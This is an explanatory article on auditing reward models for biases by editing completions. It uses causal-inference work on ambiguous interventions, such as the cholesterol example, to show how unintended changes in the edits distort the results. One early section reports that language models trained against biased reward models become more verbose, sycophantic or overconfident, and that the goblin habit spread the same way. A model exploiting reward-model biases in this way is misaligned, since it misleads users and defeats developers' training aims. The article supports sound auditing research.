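# Unintended changes in the text edits used to audit reward models

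## How reward models are tested with edited completions

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models late in chatbot training. A language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores only approximate human judgment, and some reward models give higher scores to long, flattering or confident answers even when those answers are no better.

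To test for a bias of this kind, an auditor can edit an answer so that it has the suspected property and then measure how much the score changes. This resembles a controlled experiment, but it is hard to change one property of a text without changing others. Any other differences between the two versions, called collateral changes, can also affect the score, and the auditor may then attribute the change in score to the wrong property.

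### Learning scores from comparisons

Most reward models are language models with a different last layer. An ordinary language model outputs a probability for every possible next word. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model as having an output layer that produces one number. The model takes a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ (the answer text) and outputs the score $r(x,y)$.

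The training data are comparisons. Human annotators see two completions to the same prompt and pick the better one. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores to these choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two completions with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training adjusts the model so that the choices the annotators actually made become probable under the formula. For a preferred completion $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, write the quantity to minimize as

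$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the preferred completion scores two points higher than the other, this loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the training step raises its score relative to the other's.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every completion for one prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A score of 4.1 therefore means little until it is compared with the score of another completion for the same prompt, which is why audits work with pairs.

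The comparisons also leave out the annotator's reasons. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *BiasReducer* that a preferred completion may be both longer and more confident than the rejected one. It may also be more accurate. Training can reduce the loss by raising the score for any of these properties. If length correlates with quality often enough in the data, a reward model that favors length will predict the annotators' choices fairly well, and the bias will be hard to detect from its accuracy.

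### How a bias reaches the language model

The usual training objective asks the language model for high scores and adds a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. A constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues give the known solution. The best possible model under this objective, $\pi^*$, reweights the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by the exponential of the score:

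$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If a reward model adds a bonus of $b$ points to every completion with some attribute, the odds that the optimal model produces the attribute are multiplied by $e^{b/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.02$, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in a training run, a bonus of 0.04 points would multiply the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Real training may not reach this optimum. The formula also multiplies by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so a bonus may have little effect on text that the starting model almost never writes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) make this point in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* about some of the odder biases they found.

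When a reward model favors common attributes, training against it does make them more frequent in the trained model's completions. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, against a reward model with known stylistic biases. Unnecessary verbosity, as measured by Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 0.53 before training to 0.74 after it, and the average completion grew from 274 words to 331. When Liu and colleagues first corrected the reward model's last layer to reduce its dependence on such attributes, the same training produced a verbosity measure of 0.58 and an average length of 285 words. Rated quality was also slightly higher with the correction (4.53 against 4.29 on a ten-point scale).

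OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal that the company had designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without that personality.

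In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five good reward models, including the one that led a standard benchmark at the time, and found persistent biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

A developer who learns of a bias will usually try to remove it by targeting the attribute the audit named. This can have side effects even when the bias is real. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for length while training a small Llama model, the completions got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. The same training without the penalty caused neither problem. If the audit named the wrong attribute, the developer risks similar side effects and may leave the original bias in place.

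### Why comparing averages misleads

The obvious way to look for a bias is to take a large set of completions, sort them by whether they have the attribute, and compare the average scores. With $n_1$ completions that have the attribute and $n_0$ that lack it, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{with}} r(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{without}} r(x_i,y_i)$$

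*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses sentiment to show how comparing average rewards can mislead. If the negative completions in a dataset have more typos and sloppier formatting than the positive ones, the difference in average reward includes the effect of typos and formatting. That difference can be large even if sentiment has no effect on the reward model's scores.

Suppose a reward model deducts two points for sloppy formatting and sentiment has no effect on its scores. If 60% of the negative completions and 20% of the positive ones are sloppy, the negative group loses 1.2 points on average and the positive group loses 0.4. Comparing the groups would then show a 0.8-point advantage for positive sentiment. Collecting more data of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

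OpenAI's goblin investigation relied on a more careful comparison of this type. The company compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Keeping the task fixed controls for task difficulty but not for other differences between the outputs. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so the figure alone doesn't show whether the reward favored the word or the style around it.

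Reber and colleagues compared two estimates on real reward models. One was the difference in averages, and the other came from edited completions, with each text rewritten twice to correct for changes the rewriter tends to make. The difference in averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that much of the "length bias" reported in reward models may come from using the difference in averages.

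Completions with the attribute can also be too rare to sample, which is partly why Wang and colleagues decided against a with-and-without definition of bias. In their data, about 6% of ordinary completions to questions about conspiracy theories suggested seeing a mental health professional. Triple spaces between words, another attribute they tested, appeared in none of the completions to questions about politics.

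### The edit-based audit

What the auditor wants to know is how the score of a completion would change if the target attribute changed and everything else stayed the same. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, has a standard way to write this down. For a prompt $X$, let $Y(1)$ be the completion with the attribute and $Y(0)$ the same completion without it. The average treatment effect is

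$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0))\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and completions of interest. The definition requires the two versions to match in every respect except the attribute. Any dataset contains only one of them. In medicine the other one is lost for good, since a patient who took the drug cannot also have gone without it. A text is easier to work with because somebody can write the missing version, or at least something close to it.

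That is what an edit-based audit does. The steps, with details from Wang and colleagues, are as follows.

1. The auditor states the target attribute in a sentence, such as "ends with the exact phrase 'Hope this helps!'"
2. The auditor collects prompts and samples completions to them. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, had a language model generate user prompts for each, and drew the completions from six open models of different sizes.
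3. A second language model, the rewriter, edits each completion so that it has the attribute. The instructions ask for a "minimal, targeted" change and tell the rewriter to leave mistakes and other flaws alone. By default they also tell it to preserve the approximate length, the style and the tone.
4. The reward model scores both members of the edited pair. The auditor subtracts one score from the other, which also removes the arbitrary constant for the prompt.
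5. The auditor averages the differences over all the pairs.

For $n$ edited pairs, with $y_i$ the original completion and $y_i'$ the edited one, the result is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{edit}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i)\,\big]$$

Wang and colleagues call the average difference the "bias strength" of the reward model toward the attribute. This difference equals the average treatment effect only if the edited completions are the missing versions.

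Adding an attribute to completions that lack it measures the effect on the untreated, while removing it from completions that have it measures the effect on the treated. Reber and colleagues warn that the two effects can differ substantially. For example, adding a first apology to a completion might raise its score, while adding a fifth might lower it. Wang and colleagues mostly added attributes and, to save costs, used the original completion as the version without the attribute, so their estimates are close to effects on the untreated.

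Other audits use the same basic procedure but measure the result differently. Jiang et al. edited completions along 15 attributes, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity, and counted how often an edit reversed the reward model's ranking of two completions. He et al. add a behavior to the lower-scoring completion, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and count an explanation as fully successful only if the first score rises and the second falls. Requiring both results guards against some unintended changes. If a rewriter tidies every text, for example, both scores would tend to rise, and the removal test would fail. The requirement offers less protection when the unintended change reverses along with the attribute, as length does when the rewriter adds a sentence and later removes it.

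### One edited pair

One of the shortest pairs that Wang and colleagues print shows the difficulty. The user claims to know that contrails are a cover story for "chemtrails" meant for population control, says their family thinks contrails are just ice crystals, and asks for validation. The original completion is a bare refusal, "I can't help with that." The target attribute is a suggestion to speak with a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. The rewriter kept the refusal and added, "If this is causing you distress, consider speaking with a mental health professional."

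In this edit, the rewriter left the original words untouched and added only what the attribute calls for. Wang and colleagues do not give scores for this pair, but they give averages for the attribute over prompts that ask for affirmation of a conspiracy theory. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues also tested. Its score rose by an average of 2.80, 3.20 or 2.46 points, depending on which of three rewriters made the edits. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with a lead of that size would win between 92% and 96% of comparisons.

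The added sentence did more than refer the user to a mental health professional, so the comparison does not establish that the reward model favors such referrals. The completion grew from 5 words to 18, although the rewriter was instructed to keep the length about the same. Its tone changed from curt to concerned. It gave the user a suggestion to act on, which the original did not. It also hinted that the user might be in distress, although nothing in the prompt indicated this.

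Some of these changes are arguably part of the attribute. A completion probably can't suggest professional help without giving the user something to do. Length is different, because the suggestion could replace another sentence and leave the completion the same length. Tone is less clear, because a referral can be warm or brusque and the description of the attribute does not specify which.

The mix also varies from pair to pair. In another example for the same attribute, the rewriter added 16 words to a 22-word statement that there is no credible evidence for a stolen election. This lengthened the text by about 73%, while the refusal about chemtrails more than tripled in length. The election statement also had some content before the edit, so the added sentence did not have to supply all of it. The average counts both edits as the same treatment.

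If each change made its own separate contribution to the score, the difference for the chemtrails pair would be

$$\Delta r = \Delta_{\text{length}} + \Delta_{\text{concern}} + \Delta_{\text{advice}} + \Delta_{\text{hint}}$$

The audit measures only the left-hand side of the equation, which gives one number for four unknown contributions. The contributions may also interact, since advice could affect the score more in a completion that otherwise offers nothing. Using three rewriters does not help much, because each has to lengthen a short refusal to add the suggestion.

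During training, a bonus for length would reward a language model for padding its refusals with any text, whereas a bonus for the referral would reward it for recommending therapy even in answers that were already long. Either bonus could explain the rise of about three points, so the rise alone does not show which of the four changes produced it.

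## What causal inference says about manipulations that can be done in several ways

The rewriter could have added the suggestion of professional help to the chemtrails refusal in many ways, some longer or warmer than others, and each might have changed the score by a different amount. Philosophers and epidemiologists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly with medical examples. An instruction to lower a patient's cholesterol, for instance, doesn't specify how, and the health effects can depend on the method.

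Most theories of causal inference define the effect of one variable on another through an ideal intervention, an action that sets the cause directly and disturbs nothing else. They assume that how the cause is set makes no difference to what follows. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) argue in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* that it often does, and they attribute this to variables that are defined as functions of other variables.

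### Two kinds of cholesterol

Total cholesterol can be manipulated in several ways because it combines the cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) with that in high-density lipoprotein (HDL). In a hypothetical case that Spirtes and Scheines describe, researchers conclude from an observational study that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and they recommend low-cholesterol diets. They do not know that LDL causes heart disease while HDL prevents it. The diets change the two kinds in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give very different results.

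Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when choosing a value for the variable does not settle the values of the underlying causes. They illustrate this with invented probabilities, in which each kind of cholesterol is either low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
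| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Only one combination of HDL and LDL gives a low total cholesterol, and only one gives a high total, so an instruction to set either level is clear. But a medium total can come from high HDL with low LDL, which gives a heart disease probability of 0.1, or from low HDL with high LDL, which gives 0.8.

In this invented population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so the overall heart disease rate is about 48%. Setting everyone's total to medium could cut the rate to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how it is done. Observing people would not reveal either figure. Among those whose total is naturally medium, about 27% have high HDL and 73% have high LDL, and 61% of the group have heart disease. That 61% predicts the risk well for a patient when a doctor knows only that the total is medium, but it poorly predicts what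 would happen if the doctor changed somebody's total to medium.

Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer the question "What is the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium?" An investigator could give the whole range of possible results, here 0.1 or 0.8. Someone with an idea of how often each method would occur could put prior probabilities on the methods and average over them. If a share $q$ of the manipulations work through high HDL, the average is

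$$P(\text{heart disease}) = 0.1q + 0.8(1-q) = 0.8 - 0.7q$$

With $q = 0.5$ this gives 0.45. The investigator could also answer "can't tell", which is safe but leaves out the fact that the result must be one of two numbers. A third option is to report one possible result, such as 0.1, without mentioning the other. Spirtes and Scheines call this last answer misleading and point out that a randomized trial produces this kind of answer.

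Suppose a trial uses a drug that always brings patients to a medium total cholesterol by raising HDL and keeping LDL low. The trial would correctly find a probability of 0.1, but its data would not show that a different drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given 0.8. Randomization makes the treated and untreated patients similar before the trial starts, but it doesn't affect what the drug does to them afterwards.

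### When the method makes no difference

Some variables of this kind cause no trouble. Spirtes and Scheines change the probabilities so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Its probability is now 0.1 for a low total, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.8 for a high one. There are still two ways to reach a medium total, but both give 0.3. They call such an effect determinate. An investigator could predict it correctly without knowing about HDL or LDL. Similarly, an elevator's overload alarm responds to the total weight, regardless of who is inside.

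The same manipulation can have a determinate effect on one outcome and an indeterminate effect on another. The example also includes Disease 1, which HDL causes, and Disease 2, which LDL causes. Reaching a medium total through high HDL gives a 0.9 probability of Disease 1 and a 0.3 probability of Disease 2, while reaching it through high LDL gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The effect on these two diseases therefore depends heavily on how the total is reached, even where the effect on heart disease does not.

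Spirtes and Scheines then ask what a researcher could learn from observational data alone after measuring Disease 1, Disease 2, total cholesterol and heart disease, but not HDL or LDL. Two standard assumptions connect the data to possible causes. The causal Markov principle holds that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect once its direct causes are fixed. The faithfulness principle rules out cases where two variables look independent only because several influences happen to cancel. The table groups the twelve possible effects among the four measured variables and shows what the researcher can conclude about each.

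| Manipulated variable | Outcome | HDL protects, LDL harms: ambiguity ruled out | HDL protects, LDL harms: ambiguity allowed | Only the total matters: ambiguity ruled out | Only the total matters: ambiguity allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cholesterol | Heart disease | Can't tell | Can't tell | Same as observed rate | Same as observed rate |
| Total cholesterol | Disease 1 or 2 | No effect | Can't tell | No effect | Can't tell |
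| Heart disease | Disease 1 or 2 | No effect | Can't tell | No effect | No effect |
| Heart disease | Total cholesterol | Can't tell | Can't tell | No effect | No effect |
| Disease 1 or 2 | The other of the two | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Disease 1 or 2 | Heart disease or total cholesterol | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Allowing for ambiguity raises the number of "can't tell" entries from six to ten when HDL and LDL have opposite effects. When only total cholesterol matters, the number rises from four to six, and the conclusion about heart disease still holds.

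The entries for total cholesterol and Disease 1 show why the extra caution is needed. Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, explains the reasoning behind "no effect". If two variables are independent but both are associated with a third, the third cannot be a cause of either. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are independent, and total cholesterol is associated with both, so a researcher who assumes that manipulations are unambiguous concludes that changing total cholesterol would not affect Disease 1. This conclusion is false, because changing the total requires changing HDL or LDL, and a drug that raised HDL would increase the probability of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9.

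The data sometimes contain a sign of the problem. In the example where HDL protects and LDL harms, the calculated rate of heart disease among people with a medium total is about 36% for those with Disease 1 and 77% for those without Disease 1. Disease 1 is a trace of high HDL, so it carries information about heart disease that the total leaves out. When only the total matters, the rate is 30% in both groups. A researcher who has measured some trace of the components can therefore check whether it still predicts the outcome among cases with the same total. A difference could have other explanations, such as Disease 1 itself affecting the heart, and the check would miss a component that leaves no measured trace.

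The ordinary faithfulness principle implies that the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is never determinate, because determinacy requires two probabilities to be exactly equal and the principle treats such equalities as coincidences. Spirtes and Scheines therefore modify the principle to allow them. Whether this exception is reasonable seems to depend on the mechanism. An exact equality is easy to believe for an elevator alarm but harder for a body that processes HDL and LDL differently.

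Spirtes and Scheines do not offer a complete method. If Disease 1 and Disease 2 are associated but independent conditional on another measured variable, no simple reinterpretation of the existing algorithms gives answers that are both reliable and informative. In every such case they had examined, the data indicated that the algorithm did not apply, but they had not proved that this always happens.

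### Treatments with several versions

Epidemiologists came to the same problem through practical concerns. In *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference*, Hernán and VanderWeele (2011) use the term "compound treatment" for a treatment with many possible implementations. Their example is "prevention of obesity", which could involve diet, exercise or other methods. They are especially concerned about using an estimate from a study population to make decisions. In the cholesterol example, if 80% of medium totals in a country come from high HDL, an intervention with that mix of methods would give a heart disease rate of 24%. If only 20% do, the rate would be 66%. An estimate that is correct in one country would therefore be badly wrong in the other.

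Causal inference normally writes the outcome that person $j$ would have under treatment $a$ as $Y_j(a)$. This notation already assumes that there is only one such outcome, however the person comes to receive the treatment. The assumption forms part of what the statistician Donald Rubin called the stable unit treatment value assumption. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, drop it by writing $Y_j(a,k)$ for the outcome under version $k$ of treatment $a$. If the treatment is surgery, for example, $k$ can be the surgeon who operates. The versions are harmless if

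$$Y_j(a,k) = Y_j(a,k') \quad \text{for every person } j, \text{ treatment } a \text{ and pair of versions } k, k'$$

VanderWeele had named this condition "treatment variation irrelevance" in 2009. It is stricter than Spirtes and Scheines's determinate effect, which requires only that each method produce the same probability of heart disease. If two methods each gave a 30% rate but caused the disease in different people, the effect would be determinate, but treatment variation irrelevance would fail. That difference could matter to a doctor choosing a treatment for one patient, but probably not to a health ministry interested only in the national rate.

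VanderWeele and Hernán discuss three remedies for cases where the versions do matter. One is to restrict the study to a single version, such as operations by one surgeon, which gives a clear answer to a narrower question. Another is to treat each version as a separate treatment and estimate an effect for each surgeon, which requires records of who operated on whom and enough patients per surgeon.

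The remaining remedy is to keep the broad treatment and estimate its average effect, with the versions occurring as often as they do in practice. A patient who has to decide about surgery but cannot choose the surgeon may want exactly this average. So may a policymaker who is comparing surgery with radiation, since the best surgeon cannot perform every operation. If $K(a)$ is the version a person would receive under treatment $a$, the average effect is

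$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(1,K(1))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y(0,K(0))\big]$$

An investigator can estimate this quantity without data on the versions, but must account for anything that influences both who gets the treatment and which version they get. VanderWeele and Hernán give a numerical example, put here in terms of recovery. Half of all patients recover without surgery, 70% recover with surgeon 1, and 90% recover with surgeon 2. The patients belong to two health plans of equal size, and members of one plan have surgery more often and are more likely to get surgeon 1 when they do. If everybody had surgery, 57% would get surgeon 1 and 78.6% would recover, so the effect of surgery would be 28.6 percentage points. Simply comparing patients who had surgery with those who did not gives 27.1 points, because members of the plan that uses surgeon 1 more often are overrepresented among the patients who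 had surgery.

In a randomized trial, nothing influences both treatment and version, so simply comparing the two groups gives the correct average effect. But that average depends on how versions are currently assigned. VanderWeele and Hernán therefore warn that "treatment is on average better than control" remains ambiguous. Some rarely used version of the control might be better than every version of the treatment, and the averages would not show it.

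An investigator can also state which mix of versions the question is about. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a study by Taubman and colleagues of how heart disease would change if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. Under one proposal, everyone who now exercises less would exercise for exactly 30 minutes. Under another, each of these people would exercise for an amount drawn at random from those of similar people who already exercise for 30 minutes or more. Both proposals fit the phrase "at least 30 minutes a day", but the second involves more exercise and might well prevent more disease. Each is specific enough that an investigator with good data could estimate its effect.

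A broad label can be misleading. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) discusses research on social integration and heart disease among 76,362 participants in the Nurses' Health Study. The researchers measured social integration by adding up scores for attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. After they adjusted for factors such as age, education and diabetes, the most integrated quarter developed coronary heart disease at 0.79 times the rate of the least integrated quarter. When they looked at the components separately, attending services more than once a week had a ratio of 0.82, and the other components had ratios close to 1.

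VanderWeele notes that these associations may not be causal. Even if they are, a program that raised people's social integration scores by helping them make friends might not improve their heart health. As with total cholesterol, two people can reach the same score in ways that have different consequences.

### Fat-hand interventions

Philosophers of science use the term "fat-hand intervention" for an action that changes the intended variable and also affects the outcome by another route. The image is of a hand too thick to press one key without pressing its neighbors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who gives patients a drug that has no effect on recovery. The patients expect to get better, and the expectation helps them recover, so taking the drug correlates with recovery.

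This problem differs from the ambiguity of total cholesterol. The drug is a clearly defined cause, and its effect on recovery has a definite value, which is zero. The experiment gives the wrong result because giving patients the drug also changes what they expect. Giving the other patients an identical dummy pill can prevent this, because both groups then have the same expectations. But no experiment, however well designed, could change total cholesterol while leaving both HDL and LDL unchanged.

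Scheines separates fat-hand interventions that ruin an inference from those that an investigator can correct for. If the action affects the outcome through a measured variable, the investigator can compare cases in which that variable has the same value. If the action affects the outcome directly, meaning not through any other variable in the model, the inference fails. Measuring one more variable can therefore make a correction possible. For example, investigators can compare patients with the same expectations only if someone has asked the patients what they expect.

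The same correction does not work for a total and its parts, because holding one part fixed measures the effect of the other part. Suppose an investigator tries to isolate the effect of total cholesterol by holding LDL low. The total can then rise from low to medium only if HDL rises, and the probability of heart disease falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the investigator holds HDL low instead, the total can rise only if LDL rises, and the probability increases from 0.4 to 0.8. Neither change is the effect of the total with everything else held constant, because no such effect exists in this example.

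Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, point out that the behavior of a whole cannot change unless something changes in its parts, although the parts can change while the whole stays the same. One of their examples is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves move when touched. The movement consists of a release of potassium ions in certain cells, a drop in the cells' internal pressure and a collapse of their tissue, so nobody can produce it while keeping all of these fixed. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that if every way of changing the whole also changes a certain part, making the intervention unavoidably fat-handed, that is evidence that the part helps to make up the whole.

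Whether an action looks fat-handed depends partly on which variables the investigator includes. Spirtes argues in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that whether an action counts as a manipulation of a given variable can depend on what else is in the model. If the only variables are total cholesterol and heart disease, a new diet appears to change only total cholesterol. If HDL and LDL are added, the same diet changes all three cholesterol variables, and the investigator can see that there was a choice about how to change total cholesterol.

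### Whether a vague causal question has an answer

Researchers disagree about what follows from this. On the strict view, a causal question makes sense only if it refers to a well-defined intervention. The statistician Paul Holland held that only treatments an experimenter could assign, such as drugs, diets and education, can be causes. He excluded attributes such as race and obesity because nobody can change them without also changing other characteristics of the person. Hernán argued in a 2016 article, "Does water kill?", that interventions must be well specified. That question has no single answer, since people can drink water or drown in it.

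Part of the case for strictness is practical. Someone who learns how much obesity raises mortality does not yet know what to do about it, and the available ways of reducing obesity may have different effects. The other part is statistical. To interpret an observational estimate as causal, an investigator must account for the common causes of the treatment and the outcome, and VanderWeele and Hernán observe that this is hard to check if nobody knows what the underlying treatment is. They estimate the effect of loneliness on depressive symptoms in 229 older adults and find that people above a cutoff on a loneliness scale later scored 2.44 points higher on a depression scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). In theory this could describe a trial that randomly assigned people to different levels of loneliness, but nobody could run such a trial in practice, and VanderWeele and Hernán doubt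 that the analysis accounted for every common cause.

Critics of the strict view answer that it excludes too much. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* notes that a treatment typically has many variations when described in enough detail. For example, "starting breastfeeding" covers mothers who stop early and mothers who continue for months, as well as milk from the breast and from a bottle. A rule against every variation would therefore rule out ordinary medical research. Causal questions can also have clear answers when no human could carry out the intervention. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, cites the philosopher James Woodward's example of doubling the distance between the earth and the moon. Newtonian mechanics gives a definite answer about how this would affect the tides.

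As Lundberg (2019) presents the debate in *Versions of Treatment*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl regards consistency, the link between observed outcomes and outcomes under intervention, as a consequence of the investigator's causal diagram rather than a separate assumption about treatments. On this approach, if the method of changing total cholesterol matters, the diagram is wrong and the investigator should add HDL and LDL to it, but the question about total cholesterol was still a reasonable place to start.

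Dong imagines a trial that uses diet to keep total cholesterol high in some patients and at a medium level in others. Patients in the medium group are 20% less likely to develop heart disease. Dong denies that this result has a causal interpretation, even with no confounding and no random error, because total cholesterol is an unsuitable cause in such a study. VanderWeele and Hernán's analysis of averages suggests instead that, if the trial assigned the diets at random, the 20% reduction is an effect of those diets, with the particular mix of HDL and LDL they produced. Other ways of lowering total cholesterol may not give the same reduction.

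The milder conclusion fits the cholesterol example better. "Either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on the method" is an informative answer, because it rules out 0.5 and the investigator can see what to find out next. When only the total matters, an investigator can give an exact answer without knowing the method. So a vague intervention does not make a causal question meaningless. The strict side is right, though, that in practice it can leave the answer so imprecise that nobody knows whether the treatment helps or harms, and that a single number would hide this. The argument has continued, and *Inconsistent consistency* (Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) examines how the well-defined intervention assumption fares in applied epidemiology.

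Dong proposes that an intervention is well-defined for a particular study if the effect of interest is sufficiently determinate and the intervention is a reasonable means of finding it. Both conditions depend on the outcome, so total cholesterol might be a poor choice for a study of heart disease but acceptable for a study of something else. Dong therefore asks whether to use a given variable as a cause in a given kind of study, rather than what can be a cause in general. The answer can change with the study's purpose and the data available.

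## Three ways an edit to a completion changes too much

A text has many properties, and any of them could affect a reward model's score. An edit may change more than the auditor intended because the instruction was vague, the rewriter was careless, or the target attribute is tied to another property that no editor could keep constant. Using a better rewriter reduces only the unintended changes caused by carelessness.

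### Separating the attribute from everything else

For a given prompt, let $w$ be the value of the target attribute in a completion and $z$ everything else about the text, including its tone, facts and spelling. The reward model's score is then $R(w,z)$. A rewriter that changes the attribute turns $(w,z)$ into $(w',z')$. If the edit is clean, $z'$ equals $z$. Otherwise, the score change mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of the unintended changes.

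To separate them, imagine a text that has the new attribute but matches the original in every other way. Its score would be $R(w',z)$. Adding and subtracting this score gives

$$R(w',z') - R(w,z) = \underbrace{\big[R(w',z) - R(w,z)\big]}_{\text{attribute}} + \underbrace{\big[R(w',z') - R(w',z)\big]}_{\text{collateral change}}$$

This equation is exact for any reward model. But an auditor can calculate the two parts only if somebody can write the imagined text, and an ordinary audit scores just the original and the rewrite.

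The equation changes the attribute before everything else. An auditor could equally imagine a text with the old attribute and the new everything else:

$$R(w',z') - R(w,z) = \underbrace{\big[R(w',z') - R(w,z')\big]}_{\text{attribute}} + \underbrace{\big[R(w,z') - R(w,z)\big]}_{\text{collateral change}}$$

The total is the same, but the attribute's share of it may differ. Suppose a rewriter adds a source to an answer and also tidies the formatting, with the invented scores below.

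| | Untidy formatting | Tidy formatting |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Source | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The edit raises the score by 1.5 points. If the source comes first, it accounts for 0.5 points and the formatting for 1.0. If the formatting comes first, it accounts for 0.2 points and the source for 1.3. The two figures for the source differ by 0.8, which is the interaction between the source and the formatting:

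$$I = R(w',z') - R(w,z') - R(w',z) + R(w,z)$$

Both figures are correct. A source adds 0.5 points to an untidy answer and 1.3 to a tidy one, so the auditor has to say which kind of answer the claim is about. The order makes no difference when $I$ is zero, for example when the score is the sum of a part that depends only on $w$ and a part that depends only on $z$. Reber and colleagues similarly assume that the properties a rewriter disturbs contribute separately to the score when they prove that rewriting each text twice gives the right average effect.

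*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) draws a similar distinction for human readers, between how they respond to documents that have some property and how they respond to the property itself with the rest of the document held fixed. Assigning readers to documents at random measures only the first, because changing the property means changing words, and the new words may change other things too. An edit-based audit likewise measures the effect of the rewrites, which may differ from the effect of the attribute.

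### An attribute that comes in several versions

An instruction to make an answer "more detailed" lets the rewriter either add relevant facts or pad the answer, although both are written as the single value $w'$. The score $R(w',z)$ then depends on which the rewriter chose, even if it changed nothing else. A medium cholesterol total is ambiguous in the same way, because different mixes of HDL and LDL can produce it.

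Experiments with language models as judges suggest that adding facts and adding padding can have very different effects on the judge's preference. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 answered questions in several styles and then compared each answer with its ordinary answer to the same question. Answers written to be comprehensive won 65.8% of the comparisons. Answers made by pasting the ordinary answer three times won less than half, as did answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details.

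Hu and colleagues also collected scores from ten reward models. The average score was 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 4.09 for detailed ones, and all ten models ranked the three styles in that order. They describe this as length bias. Their experiments with the judge suggest that the detailed answers could also have scored higher because they contained more information. The reward models did not score the padded answers, so these scores don't show which explanation is right.

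An invented example shows what happens when an audit mixes versions. An auditor wants to know whether a reward model favors detail and assigns each completion at random to one of two rewriters. Both add 40 words and leave the existing text alone. Rewriter A adds relevant facts, which raises the score by 0.8 points on average. Rewriter B restates what the answer already contains, which lowers the score by 0.3. The auditor pools the results and finds an average effect of

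$$\frac{0.8 + (-0.3)}{2} = 0.25$$

The reward model gives much higher scores for added facts and lower scores for padding. The report would probably conclude instead that the model mildly rewards detail, based on an effect of 0.25 that matches neither rewriter's edits.

More data would make this conclusion look firmer. If individual score changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 around each rewriter's average, 100 edited pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.40. With 10,000 pairs, the interval shrinks to about 0.24 to 0.26. Both intervals exclude 0.8 and −0.3.

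The average also depends on the share of completions each rewriter edits. If rewriter A edits a share $p$ of them, the average is $1.1p - 0.3$, which is negative when $p$ is below about 27%. Two auditors using different rewriters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same reward model.

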